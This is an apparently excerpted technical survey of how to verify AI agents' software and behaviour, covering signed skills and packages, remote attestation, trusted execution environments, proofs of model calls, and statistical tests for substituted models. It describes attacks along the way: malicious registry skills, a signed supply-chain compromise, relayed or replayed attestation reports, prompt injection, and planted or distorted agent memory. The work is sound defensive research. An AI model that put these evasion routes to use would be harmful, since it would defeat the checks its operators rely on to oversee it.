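ClawHub is a public registry of skills for OpenClaw. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a report by Cisco that attackers had planted more than 800 malicious skills there, roughly 20% of the registry. In June, the European Union's cybersecurity service CERT-EU described a deceptive skill called "DeepSeek-Claw" that led developers and agents to run harmful installation steps. A developer who copies such steps into a command line bypasses any check on skills.

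Broader surveys found much lower rates. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or about 0.16%. The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them. The most common technique (159 instances) was downloading and running a remote script, and a signature on the skill's own files would not cover that script. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, one actor who impersonated known brands accounted for 54.1% of the malicious skills. Signatures are especially useful against impersonation if the user already knows the real brand's key or identity.

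The rates differ partly because harmful skills arrive in bursts. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 harmful skills from ClawHub and found they reflected a few large campaigns. Registry scans also miss some harmful skills. *MalSkills* (2026) flagged 620 of about 150,000 skills, and its researchers confirmed by hand that 400 were malicious. Of those 400, 262 were in three registries that already had security checks.

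The attack on TanStack, which publishes widely used JavaScript libraries, is the strongest evidence against relying on signatures, because the harmful packages had valid ones. According to SLSA, an attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code, and a badly configured automated task ran the attacker's program with the project's own permissions. The program planted code in a cache that the release process used. During a later release, that code copied the build system's login token from memory and used it to sign and publish 84 malicious package files. The attack then spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral.

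Hartman (2026), in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*, called this the first documented malware on the npm package registry with valid SLSA Build Level 3 provenance. The SLSA project accepts that the provenance was cryptographically valid but disputes the level, because npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2. A Level 3 system would have prevented one build from altering another's cache and prevented the build's code from accessing the signing identity. The project is defending its own framework, but its argument rests on specific requirements that the build system did not meet.

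A check by the recipient would have passed anyway, because the provenance correctly identified the expected project and release process. But both release runs that published harmful packages ended in failure, so an alert on packages from failed runs could have caught them within minutes. An independent rebuild from the same source could also have exposed the attack by producing different files, at least for software whose builds are exactly repeatable. A company that had pinned every library in its agent to a specific digest would have kept the old versions until someone approved an infected one.

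### From the signed file to the running program

A launch check examines files shortly before they run. If the starter checks the deployment agent's prompt file and the agent then opens it again, someone could replace the file in between. The starter can prevent this by reading the file once and passing the agent the copy it checked.

After launch, the agent's memory also contains text that nobody signed, such as its conversation, tool results and notes from earlier sessions. An intruder with administrative control can change the program in memory without changing its files. Comparing the digests of running images, as JFrog's product does, shows which image a container started from but not what is in its memory now.

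NemoClaw continues to check program files after launch. According to NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs*, it computes the digest of each program on first use and blocks the program's network requests if someone later replaces the file. A program replaced before its first use would pass this comparison, though NemoClaw makes system folders read-only to prevent that. The comparison also misses changes made only in memory.

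The production gateway runs on another machine and cannot observe any of these checks, so it needs remote attestation to verify what the agent's host is running.

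## Remote attestation: evidence of what is running on another machine

The admission controller and starter program that check the deployment agent's image and prompt run on the agent's side of the network. An intruder who controls the host can disable the starter and still send the production gateway the approved digests. With remote attestation, a security chip or the processor signs the measurements instead.

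### Roles in the IETF's architecture

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues set out the IETF's general design for attestation in RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*. The document defines roles and the information that passes between them, but no message formats.

| Role | What it does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence, usually signed measurements of its own software | The agent's host |
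| Verifier | Judges the evidence and signs an attestation result | The company's attestation server |
| Relying party | Uses the result to decide what to allow | The production gateway |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the approved measurements | The build team and the suppliers of the operating system |
| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware that signs the evidence | The chip maker |

The verifier is separate from the gateway because evidence differs between chip makers and judging it takes specialised software. The gateway then only has to check one signature and apply its own rule to the verifier's result. For example, it might accept releases only from hosts that match exactly, but let other hosts read old logs.

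The attester has two parts, one of which measures the other. The measured part must not be able to alter the measuring part or use its signing key. Otherwise, an agent that had been tampered with could forge a report saying it was unmodified.

Birkholz and colleagues describe two routes for the evidence. In the passport model, the agent's host sends evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result and shows that result to any service that asks. SPIRE's issuer could require such a result before it gives a process a credential. In the background-check model, the host sends its evidence to the gateway, which forwards it to the verifier. The gateway gets a new judgement for each release, but every release depends on the verifier being available. The evidence passing through the gateway may include exact firmware versions, which would help an attacker choose a target.

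Anyone who can change the verifier's rules can make it approve any software. The gateway can require the verifier to attest to its own software first, but then the gateway has to evaluate that evidence. At some point, an administrator has to decide to trust someone and install that party's public key.

### Measured start-up

A TPM, the security chip that can identify a machine to SPIRE, also contains registers for recording what software the machine has started. Software cannot write a chosen value into one of these registers. It can only extend the register:

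new register = hash(old register ‖ measurement)

The measurement is the digest of the next piece of software, and ‖ means joining two values end to end. 3mdeb (2020) reproduces the calculation in a short script that joins the old value to the new digest and hashes the result. The hash cannot be reversed, so software cannot remove a measurement once it is in the register, as Arthur and Challener explain in *Platform Configuration Registers*.

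Each stage of start-up measures the next one before running it. On the deployment agent's host, the register *R* starts at zero and changes three times:

| Step | What does the measuring | What it measures | Register afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start-up code in read-only memory | Bootloader, *m*₁ | *R*₁ = hash(0 ‖ *m*₁) |
| 2 | Bootloader | Operating system kernel, *m*₂ | *R*₂ = hash(*R*₁ ‖ *m*₂) |
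| 3 | Kernel | Agent's image, *m*₃ | *R*₃ = hash(*R*₂ ‖ *m*₃) |

Suppose an intruder installs an altered kernel. The genuine bootloader measures the altered kernel before starting it, so the register becomes *R*₂′ = hash(*R*₁ ‖ *m*₂′). The altered kernel then runs a different agent but reports the approved digest, *m*₃. The final value is hash(*R*₂′ ‖ *m*₃), which differs from *R*₃ even though the last measurement is the approved one.

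To hide the change, the altered kernel would need to find a value *x* for which hash(*R*₂′ ‖ *x*) = *R*₃. A Stack Exchange answer points out that this would mean breaking the hash function. Adding the genuine *m*₂ afterwards does not help, because *m*₂′ is still in the chain. Restarting the machine clears the register, but the read-only code then starts measuring again.

The TPM signs the registers together with a challenge from the verifier, and the host adds a log of the individual measurements. The verifier recalculates the register values from the log and compares the result with the signed value. The log needs no separate protection, because changing an entry would change the result. The verifier can also use the log to find which measurement differs from what it expected.

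Nothing measures the read-only code in step 1, so the verifier has to trust the manufacturer to have made it correctly. The registers also record only how the machine started. If an intruder exploits a flaw in the running kernel at 15:00, *R*₂ stays the same, and the kernel can give a false measurement for every image it starts afterward.

*Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay) describes a full attestation procedure for network devices. A router typically runs a small, stable set of software, but a host for agents may start dozens of images in a different order each day, and each order gives a different final value. The host's verifier therefore has to check each log entry instead of comparing only the final value.

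### A report from a trusted execution environment

With a TPM, the verifier has to trust the host's entire operating system and whoever administers it. A trusted execution environment reduces what the verifier has to trust to a hardware-isolated area of the processor. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) compares six kinds. Intel SGX protects selected parts of a program, while Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine. Confidential virtual machines suit agents because an agent's program and libraries can run in them largely unchanged. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and blocks the cloud operator's software from accessing it.

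The processor measures the virtual machine's initial contents before it starts. Later, software inside can request a report, which the processor signs with a key that the chip maker has certified. The report includes the measurement, the versions of the processor's firmware and a small field that the requesting software can fill. The agent uses this field to connect the report to its requests:

1. The agent's program creates a key pair inside the virtual machine and keeps the private key there.
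2. The verifier sends a random challenge.
3. The program computes the digest of the challenge joined to its public key and puts it in the free field.
4. The processor signs the report, and the program sends it to the verifier with the public key.
5. The verifier checks the signature and firmware versions, compares the measurement with the reference value, and recomputes the digest in the free field.
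6. The verifier signs a result that includes the public key, and the company's issuer puts the same key in the agent's ten-minute credential.
7. The agent signs its release request with the private key.

The challenge prevents an intruder from reusing a report recorded before the machine was altered. The digest of the public key shows that the measured software supplied that key. The software could still export the private key, so the company's reviewers have to confirm that the approved program never does.

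Challenges require the verifier to store one value for each agent. Timestamps would avoid this, but many trusted execution environments lack a trusted clock. Birkholz and colleagues describe a third option, in which a server periodically sends everyone the same new identifier and each report must include a recent one. This is easier to manage with thousands of agents, but an intruder can reuse a report until the identifier changes.

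### Relayed reports

Suppose an intruder has altered host A, while host B still runs the approved software. Host A forwards the verifier's challenge to host B, which produces a genuine report, and host A presents that report as its own. The challenge is fresh and every signature is valid, but the report describes the wrong machine. To prevent this, Birkholz and colleagues require evidence to be securely tied to the environment it describes.

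The public key's digest prevents this simple relay. The report covers host B's key, so host A cannot substitute its own key, and host A does not have host B's private key. But if the approved program on host B signs any request from another machine, host A can send it the release to sign. The approved program must therefore sign only requests from its own agent.

An outsider could also rent a genuine confidential virtual machine and run a copy of the company's image. Its measurement would match the company's, because a measurement identifies software, not its owner. Birkholz and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a company wants to admit only laptops it owns, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. The company's verifier needs a list of its own machines, or some secret that only the company can give to a new virtual machine.

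The agent can use the same key for the session proof in Okutomi's channel-bound draft. The gateway could then link the measured software to the key, and the key to the current connection and task.

### Old measurements and stale reference values

A newly signed report can contain an old measurement. If the agent's virtual machine started on Monday, a report signed on Friday over a new challenge still contains Monday's measurement of the initial contents. Birkholz and colleagues make the signer responsible for ensuring that saved values are still accurate, and they accept that the machine can change immediately after it reports. Regular restarts limit how long an undetected change in memory can last, but they interrupt sessions.

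The host can also restore a confidential virtual machine from an earlier snapshot. Forough and colleagues warn that an agent restored this way can pass attestation while working from outdated memory. For example, the deployment agent might return to its state from before an engineer cancelled the release of version 4.2. Preventing this requires a counter that the host cannot turn back, or a check of the task's current state at the gateway.

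Reference values can be out of date too. If the build team approves an urgent repair but the verifier still has yesterday's list of reference values, the verifier will refuse the repaired agent. It will also keep accepting a flawed version until someone removes that version's measurement. Results the verifier has already signed remain usable until they expire, so the company should keep their lifetimes as short as those of its credentials.

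The build team cannot supply all the reference values itself, because the measurement may cover the cloud provider's firmware. If that firmware is updated and the new value arrives late, every agent can fail attestation at once. A format in the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, still a draft in March 2026, would give suppliers a common way to send reference values and endorsements to verifiers. A verifier can also accept a set or range of values, which allows a gradual update but keeps the older software acceptable for longer.

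### What the report covers for an agent

Protecting one component does not protect the others it depends on. Forough and colleagues sketch a single-agent design in which the protected area contains the agent's program, local memory and credentials, but not outside tools, storage or data sources.

| Part of the runtime | Does the evidence usually cover it? |
|---|---|
| Virtual machine's firmware and kernel | Yes |
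| Agent's program | Yes, if it is in the measured image or the system measures it on loading |
| System prompt | Only if measured software checks the prompt file |
| Weights of a model on the same machine | Sometimes |
| Model called through another company's interface | No |
| Tools on other servers | No |
| Conversation and stored memory | Usually not |

Model weights are difficult to attest because large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which most trusted execution environments do not cover. NVIDIA's H100 can protect data in its memory and attest to its own state. Forough and colleagues cite benchmarks in which this protection reduced throughput by 4–8%. The GPU's report shows that the protection is on, but something else has to compute a digest of the weights.

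The provider of a hosted model could replace the model without changing anything in the agent's attestation report. The provider could publish attestation evidence for its own servers, but the agent's operator cannot produce that evidence on the provider's behalf.

The conversation has no reference value because nobody can approve its text in advance. Measured software can still record a digest of each input and output, so an auditor can later confirm which text led to a request.

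### Several agents in one confidential virtual machine

Giving every agent its own confidential virtual machine is slow and resource-intensive. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono et al., 2025) reports that each machine took about 18 seconds to start in tests. AMD's technology also limits a server to roughly 500 of these machines. The paper presents Omega, a system whose core, the Trusted Agent Platform, runs many agents inside one confidential virtual machine.

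Omega uses privilege levels that AMD's processor enforces. A small monitor at the highest level records the start-up measurements. The platform and the program that manages the agents run at the next level, and the agents and their models run at the lowest. An agent cannot read the platform's memory, and it can send data over the network only through the platform. The platform also isolates the agents from one another.

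Omega runs the full attestation on first contact rather than for each task. The user sends a challenge, and the platform returns a processor report whose free field covers the challenge, the platform's public key and a digest of the GPU's report. The digest prevents a host from combining a good processor report with a good GPU report from another machine. The user and the platform then agree on a secret key for later requests.

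When a task runs, Omega combines stored measurements of the agent, model and policy with new measurements of the user's input, the user's policy and the result. Bodea and colleagues measured the time for each part:

| What Omega attests | Time |
|---|---|
| Platform | 8.3 seconds |
| Model | 15.6 seconds |
| Agent | 1.6 seconds |
| Input and output of one task | About 0.2 seconds |

Omega takes about 26 seconds to attest the first task, but it can attest later ones in about 0.2 seconds if it reuses the stored measurements. That is fast enough to attest every production release. However, the saving depends on components continuing to behave as measured, and Omega does not try to defend against a component that an attacker compromises after the check.

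Bodea and colleagues also analysed the protocol with Tamarin, an automated prover. They proved that a user who accepts a report has a result from a genuine Omega system, even if an attacker controls the network. The proof assumes that the processor's and GPU's attestation is sound, so it does not cover flaws in the hardware.

The prototype lacked the design's separation by privilege level, and the team also ran its performance tests without the measured start-up. From a separate measurement, they estimated that switching between levels would add at most 0.03% to the time a task takes. The isolation between agents remains untested. Isolation matters more here than with separate virtual machines, because a flaw in the shared platform could expose every agent on it.

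Even so, the tests give a rough idea of what sharing saves. New agents started in about a tenth of a second, and peak memory use was about a tenth of that with separate confidential virtual machines. Each step of a task took 36% longer on average than in ordinary containers, which lack this protection and used an unprotected GPU.

Omega's reports are most useful when all the agents are on one platform. If the deployment agent delegates testing to an agent at another company, the gateway needs evidence about both agents and evidence that the test result came from the second. Forough and colleagues list such delegation chains as an open problem and note that Omega does not fully solve it. Other designs they review address different parts of the problem. AttestMCP adds attestation to connections between agents and tools, and BlockA2A uses a blockchain to keep a shared record of exchanges between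 organisations.

### Chip makers and the physical attacks of 2025

Every report from a trusted execution environment depends on the chip maker, which certifies the signing keys and writes the firmware. A flaw in either can make false reports look genuine. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk includes CacheWarp, which in 2023 became the first software-based attack to defeat SEV-SNP's integrity protection, and two attacks on Intel TDX in 2024. In February 2025, Google disclosed that a weakness in how AMD processors check the signature on their own low-level code could let an attacker load a malicious version.

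Chip makers can often fix such flaws with an update, as AMD did for the one Google found. Because reports include firmware versions, a verifier can then reject machines without the update, but only after someone raises the minimum version in its rules.

WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, three attacks published in 2025, are harder to repair. All three require physical access to the server. The first two worked only on machines with an older type of memory, according to SecurityWeek, but TEE.fail also worked on newer ones with Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP. SC Media reports that the TEE.fail researchers extracted secret keys using inexpensive equipment. Someone with an attestation key can sign a report for software that is not running. The researchers also passed NVIDIA's GPU attestation while running the work outside the GPU's protection.

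The machines were fully up to date, so a check of firmware versions would not have revealed the problem. Intel (2025) replied that TEE.fail did not change its position that its technology is not designed to resist physical attacks of this type. AMD also issued an advisory, and SC Media reported at the time that neither company planned a fix. Bodea and colleagues also exclude physical attacks from Omega's threat model.

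These replies are consistent with the makers' stated limits, but they weaken a common reason for using the technology. Companies often adopt confidential virtual machines so that they don't have to trust the cloud operator, whose staff have physical access to the servers. After TEE.fail, these companies still have good protection from an intruder who controls only the operator's software, but they have to trust the operator to guard the building and vet its staff.

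An attacker who extracts a key from one server can also use it to sign reports anywhere. A verifier that accepts every genuine chip from a maker could therefore be deceived with a key from a server in the attacker's home. Before these attacks, Birkholz and colleagues noted that physical possession makes many attacks possible, and suggested that owners endorse only their own devices. If a company accepts only the chips in its own locked server rooms, an attacker must get a key from one of those machines.

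### VET: signed records of calls to a model

In *VET Your Agent*, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) assume that the agent's host is malicious. Their framework, Verifiable Execution Traces (VET), attaches proofs to an agent's outputs. An Agent Identity Document lists the agent's model and tools, the kind of proof to expect from each, and digests of the functions that build requests and interpret replies. The agent's identifier is a digest of the whole document.

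When the model runs on another company's servers, VET uses a Web Proof. The host and a third party called a notary jointly open a TLS connection to the provider. Each has only part of the secret keys, so the host cannot fabricate a reply and the notary cannot read the conversation. The notary signs a commitment to the exchange, a short value that fixes its contents without revealing them. The host can then reveal selected parts of the exchange to the gateway and hide others, such as its API key.

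For the deployment agent, such a proof could show that the provider's server answered "release version 4.2" to a request built with the approved prompt, which an attestation report from the agent's own machine does not directly show. But the proof does not identify the weights behind the provider's interface, because VET assumes that outside services behave as described. VET also assumes that the notary is honest and protects its signing key.

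Grigor and colleagues measured response times for several models, using 500-byte requests and replies of about 1,000 bytes. They also tested a simpler alternative, a proxy that runs inside a trusted execution environment, forwards the call and signs a record of it.

| Model | Direct call | Through the proxy | With a notary, first message | With a notary, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 s | 2.29 s | 3.30 s | 7.30 s |
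| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 1.97 s | 2.46 s | 6.61 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 s | 4.68 s | 5.34 s | 8.86 s |
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 s | 0.76 s | 1.33 s | 5.94 s |

The notary's reported overhead is typically under threefold, which is accurate for the first message, but by the 32nd, calls took between 1.9 and 7.9 times as long as direct ones. The delay depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model, and it grows because each request repeats the conversation so far. Real agents often send much longer prompts than those in the test, and the researchers' own notary accepted at most 64 kilobytes in each direction per session.

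The proxy is much faster, but it has access to the conversation and API key in plaintext and depends on the same hardware that the 2025 attacks defeated. In a trading-agent demonstration, Grigor and colleagues used the proxy for public market data and the notary for calls to the model. A decision took 5.8 seconds this way, compared with 4.2 seconds if the model calls also went through the proxy.

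VET does not show that a proof is recent, so a host can present an old one. The host can also choose which results to reveal. If it wants version 3.9 released, it can ask the model repeatedly until one reply recommends 3.9, then submit only the proof of that reply. Grigor and colleagues suggest adding timestamps or public random values to prevent the reuse of old proofs. Preventing selective disclosure would require recording every attempt in a way the host cannot bypass.

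### BAID: proofs that a program ran

*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs instead of trusted hardware. Such a proof can show that a particular program produced a particular result without revealing the program's private inputs. The paper's system, BAID, includes a digest of the agent's program in the agent's identity, so someone who steals the agent's signing key still cannot make a valid proof with a different program.

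BAID first proves that the operator's face matches a stored template, then that the agent's configuration matches a digest on a blockchain. After that, it produces a proof for every turn the agent takes. Each new proof includes a check of the previous one, so a host cannot remove or reorder turns without breaking the chain of proofs.

The prototype ran on a computer with an Apple M1 chip and 16 gigabytes of memory:

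| Stage | Time to make the proof | Time to check it | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's face | 15.0 s | 14 ms | 238 KB |
| Configuration | 31.4 s | 28 ms | 488 KB |
| First turn | 40.1 s | 43 ms | 737 KB |
| Second turn | 37.7 s | 74 ms | 987 KB |
| Third turn | 38.3 s | 93 ms | 1,236 KB |

Checking the proofs is fast, but making all five takes about 163 seconds for programs that ran for 73 milliseconds in total. Each extra turn adds about 250 kilobytes, so if growth stays linear, the final proof for a 50-turn task would be about 13 megabytes. The company could tolerate this for one release a day, but not for an agent that makes hundreds of short requests.

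The proofs also cover less than the name "execution proof" suggests. The face check proves only that two sets of numbers are similar. Under the condition Lin and colleagues state, a host that has the stored template could submit it as the new scan and pass. A camera that signs its images would make this harder, but the company would then have to trust the camera.

BAID also leaves the model's calculation unproven. It treats the model as an outside service and tries to prove that the reply came over a genuine TLS connection. Lin and colleagues list checks on the server's certificate, the connection's keys and the decrypted reply. In ordinary TLS, both ends share the keys that protect the data, so a malicious host could write a false reply, encrypt it correctly and pass those checks. VET's notary prevents this by withholding part of the keys from the host. BAID would need a similar third party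 to prevent it too.

Proving a large model's calculation directly takes much longer. Grigor and colleagues cite about 15 seconds for a proof for a network with only 61,000 weights, while large language models have billions. They estimate that cryptographic proofs take roughly 100 to 10,000 times as long as the original computation, compared with at most 1.3 times for running it in a trusted execution environment. Attested hardware is more practical for a company that runs its own model in its own locked server room. A notary is more useful when the model belongs to another company and each decision is important enough to justify a few seconds' delay.

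## Drift: detecting that an approved agent has changed

An attestation report describes an agent's software at one moment, but the agent can later change and keep the same name and key. Suppose the company approved the deployment agent on Monday. By Friday, an engineer may have edited its system prompt, the model provider may have replaced the model, and the agent may have added notes to its memory. Some of these changes are much easier to detect than others.

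### Four kinds of drift

| Kind of drift | Example in the deployment agent | What a digest can show | What the company has to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed configuration | An engineer adds a line to the system prompt | Exactly whether a file has changed | Nothing |
| Substituted model | The provider answers with a cheaper model | Exactly whether the weights have changed, but only if the company holds them | Whether another company's interface still serves the same model |
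| Accumulated memory or learned skills | The agent saves a note about skipping slow tests | That the contents have changed, as they normally do | Whether the new contents will alter the agent's actions |
| Changed behaviour | The agent runs fewer tests before each release | Nothing, because there is no file to compare | Whether the difference exceeds normal variation |

Changes to an agent's configuration, model or memory can change its behaviour. But behaviour can also change while the agent stays the same, for example because its work has changed, so unusual behaviour alone does not prove drift. Conversely, an altered prompt may have no visible effect until a rare situation arises.

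### Changed configuration

The company can detect changed files by repeating the launch comparison while the agent runs, provided it uses the right reference. JFrog's product, which compares running images with the company's registry, also raises an alert if the stored original is missing. A clean-up job may have deleted the original, or someone may have installed the image without using the registry. Either way, the product's scanner cannot check the image for newly discovered flaws.

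However, a registry holds whatever someone last put there. If an intruder replaces both the stored image and the running one, they will still match, so the company should compare the deployment agent's image with the signed release record instead. It also has to check the prompt, the tools and the choice of model, which may not be in the image.

### The Agent Trust Infrastructure experiment

Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, measured how well such checks stop attacks. Their November experiment simulated eight organisations, each with its own certificate authority and five agents for university offices such as admissions and financial aid. ATI can refuse a request at four points:

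1. **Identity:** The sender must sign the request with its own key.
2. **Issuer:** The sender's certificate must be valid and come from an accepted authority that vouches only for its own organisation.
3. **Configuration:** The agent about to run must have its approved model, tools and system prompt.
4. **Permission:** Each database read or write must comply with a few fixed rules.

A signed log also records the actions that ATI allows, but it blocks nothing.

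Nguyen and Husain wrote 14 attacks, each with five wordings, and ran every wording three times on each of five models, for a total of 75 trials per attack. The models were all older or small: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The attack trials used two of the eight organisations. Five judge models then voted on whether each attack had failed.

The researchers added the checks one at a time, so each column below includes the checks to its left. Each number is the percentage of trials in which the attack failed. Italics mark values that Nguyen and Husain inferred from how the checks work.

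| Attack | No checks | Identity | + Issuer | + Configuration | + Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with no credentials | 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Agent told to leak another office's data | 44 | 61 | 68 | 69 | 67 |
| Insider asking for a bulk export | 96 | 87 | 84 | 77 | 81 |
| Stolen or forged certificate | 53 | 56 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Processed transaction sent again | 15 | 13 | 17 | 15 | 75 |
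| Prompt injection | 51 | 53 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| Replaced model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Replaced tool | 79 | 77 | 81 | 100 | 100 |
| Outside organisation ordering a change to records | 15 | 19 | 13 | 16 | 71 |
| Compromised partner organisation | 37 | 37 | 93 | 100 | 100 |
| Private data combined from two offices | 31 | 21 | 23 | 29 | 32 |
| Expired certificate | 54 | *54* | 100 | *100* | *100* |
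| Authority vouching for another organisation | 75 | *75* | 100 | *100* | *100* |
| Altered system prompt | 27 | *27* | *27* | 100 | *100* |
| All attacks | 43 | 49 | 61 | 76 | 84 |

The configuration checks stopped every attempt to replace the model, replace a tool or alter the prompt. They mattered most when the model was replaced, because nothing else ever stopped that. The substitute, GPT-3.5-Turbo, did the agent's job, so the swap wasn't visible in the conversation. Even without the checks, an altered prompt sometimes failed because the model refused to follow it.

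Prompt injection stayed near 52% because the attack leaves the agent's identity and configuration intact. The result depended heavily on the model, with two models never resisting the injection and another resisting it in 93% of trials. Scores for attacks that no check targeted moved by 10 to 25 points between columns, which Nguyen and Husain treat as noise. The overall rise from 43% to 84% is much larger, but it averages attacks they chose themselves, most of which had a matching check.

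The checks had little effect on ordinary work. Across six harmless tasks, 82 of 90 trials succeeded without ATI (91%) and 83 of 90 succeeded with it (92%). On one laptop, the checks added about 174 microseconds to a request with one tool call, or roughly 0.02% of a one-second model call. Signatures took up most of that time. Comparing the configuration took 0.2 microseconds, excluding the time to compute the prompt's digest.

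The experiment has several weaknesses. The whole simulation ran in one process, so no request crossed a real network. Some models returned empty replies in the early runs, which may have distorted the starting figures. Four of the five judges were also among the models under test. The tool check compared only the names of a module and a function, so an edit that kept both names would have passed.

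ATI also checked the configuration only when a request first entered the group of organisations, and did not check the agents that the request reached later. The measurements came from the agent's own host, so a dishonest host could have reported the approved values. Hardware-signed reports would make that harder, but the prototype did not include them.

The biggest limitation for the production gateway is that the testbed checked the agent receiving the request, whereas the gateway needs to check the agent that sent it. Nguyen and Husain's released software does check the sender, but the published results do not cover this software. The sender's certificate authority puts the approved model, tools and prompt digest in the sender's identity token. Each request then includes a signed report of the sender's current configuration, which the receiver compares with the approved one.

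### Testing a model behind another company's interface

A configuration check can show which model the agent's program requests, but not which weights the provider uses to answer. Providers sometimes train a model further, store its weights at lower precision to save money, or send some requests to a cheaper model. An outsider can test for these changes only by sending prompts and comparing the answers statistically, since the same model can answer the same prompt differently.

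Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed an early test of this kind. It collects answers to the same prompts from a reference copy of the model, *P*, and from the provider's interface, *Q*. It then compares pairs of answers and counts the positions at which both have the same token (a word or part of a word). If *S*(*A*, *B*) is the average count for one answer from *A* and one from *B*, the test computes

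*D* = *S*(*P*, *P*) + *S*(*Q*, *Q*) − 2*S*(*P*, *Q*).

If the models are the same, answers from *P* resemble answers from *Q* as much as answers within each group resemble each other, and *D* is close to zero. To decide whether *D* is too large to be due to chance, the test can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times, recompute *D* each time, and count how often it is at least as large as the original value.

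With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test detected altered models in a median of 77.4% of trials, with a 5% false-alarm rate. In summer 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 Llama endpoints (addresses where a provider offers a model). Each test cost less than $1, but hourly testing is expensive.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents an affordable way to check a model frequently. It uses the log probabilities that some providers return, which show how likely each of several possible next tokens was. The monitor sends the single letter "x", asks for one token and compares the average log probabilities over time. It can detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for the 2024 test.

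One study monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. Of the providers asked about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details. The study's method cannot distinguish a new model from new server software. It also requires log probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable endpoints on the OpenRouter platform returned.

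The same group's second method, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), needs only the text of the answers. It searches for prompts where two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. With randomness set to the minimum, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but at a tie it sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the weights can break the tie, so that only one token appears. The researchers found such prompts for 78% of the 131 endpoints they tried.

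They then checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. In one case, the provider, Together AI, confirmed in its public change log that it had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to an entirely different model with 14 billion.

These two methods show whether an endpoint has changed since the last check. They do not show whether it served the right model in the first place, and a provider could learn to recognise their unusual prompts. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) uses prompts that look like ordinary traffic, to counter a provider that answers some prompts with a substitute model but sends suspicious-looking ones to the real model.

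Partial substitution is still difficult to detect because honest providers also use different settings. For example, they choose different temperatures, which control how random a model's answers are. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, take advantage of the fact that such settings shift all the answers a little, while occasional substitution makes a few answers very unusual. They run the advertised model on their own computer and score each answer from the provider:

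*z* = Σ(*sₜ* − *Hₜ*) / √(Σ*σₜ*²).

Here, *sₜ* is the surprise of token *t*, the negative logarithm of its probability under the advertised model. *Hₜ* is the expected surprise at that point, and *σₜ*² is the variance of the surprise. The test finds the temperature that best centres the scores of all the answers on zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. In the main tests, it flagged an endpoint if the count out of 200 answers exceeded a threshold of 5 to 8, depending on the model and the type of request.

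The October paper reports false-alarm rates of at most 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints. When a tenth of the answers came from a substitute, the test detected the substitute at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Adapted versions of the 2024 and 2025 tests detected none of the main substitutions at that rate with short answers and the same number of requests.

The test was worst at detecting substitution by the previous release of the same model. At one provider, it detected this substitution 33% of the time with short answers and 69% with long ones. It almost never detected the substitution when the long answers came from the developer's own copy of the old release.

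| Test | What it requires | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Reference answers | Under $1 a test, or $146 a year for hourly checks | Misses occasional substitution |
| Chauvin and colleagues, log probabilities | Log probabilities from the provider | $0.14 a year for hourly checks | Most endpoints do not return them |
| Chauvin and colleagues, tied tokens | A prompt that produces a tie | $2.20 a year for hourly checks | Cannot identify the cause of a change |
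| Mei and colleagues | The advertised model's weights and a graphics processor | Under $0.16 in provider charges for 200 requests | Weak against the model's previous release |

The yearly costs assume GPT-4.1 prices, so they are useful mainly for comparison. With a closed model, the company has no weights to run locally, so it can test only for changes unless it can get trusted reference answers.

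Model substitution seems to be common among unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 endpoints at three popular resellers by matching their answers to those of known models, and 11 failed. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was 84% accurate through Google's own interface but only about 37% accurate through the resellers. These resellers are not representative of official providers, and the researchers warn that an endpoint that passes once may still change later.

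All these tests sample an endpoint's answers. They can't show which model produced the particular answer behind a request to release version 4.2.

### Memory and learned skills

An agent with a memory is supposed to change. The deployment agent's notes will have a new digest after almost every session, so a mismatch shows little except that the agent has been working.

A temporary instruction can become a lasting unsafe rule if an agent stores it without its time limit, as *MemSecBench* (2026) illustrates. For example, an engineer might tell the deployment agent to skip the slow tests for today's urgent repair, and the agent might save only "skip the slow tests". Attackers can also plant harmful notes in an agent's memory. Every combination of agent program and model in the benchmark was vulnerable to memory attacks.

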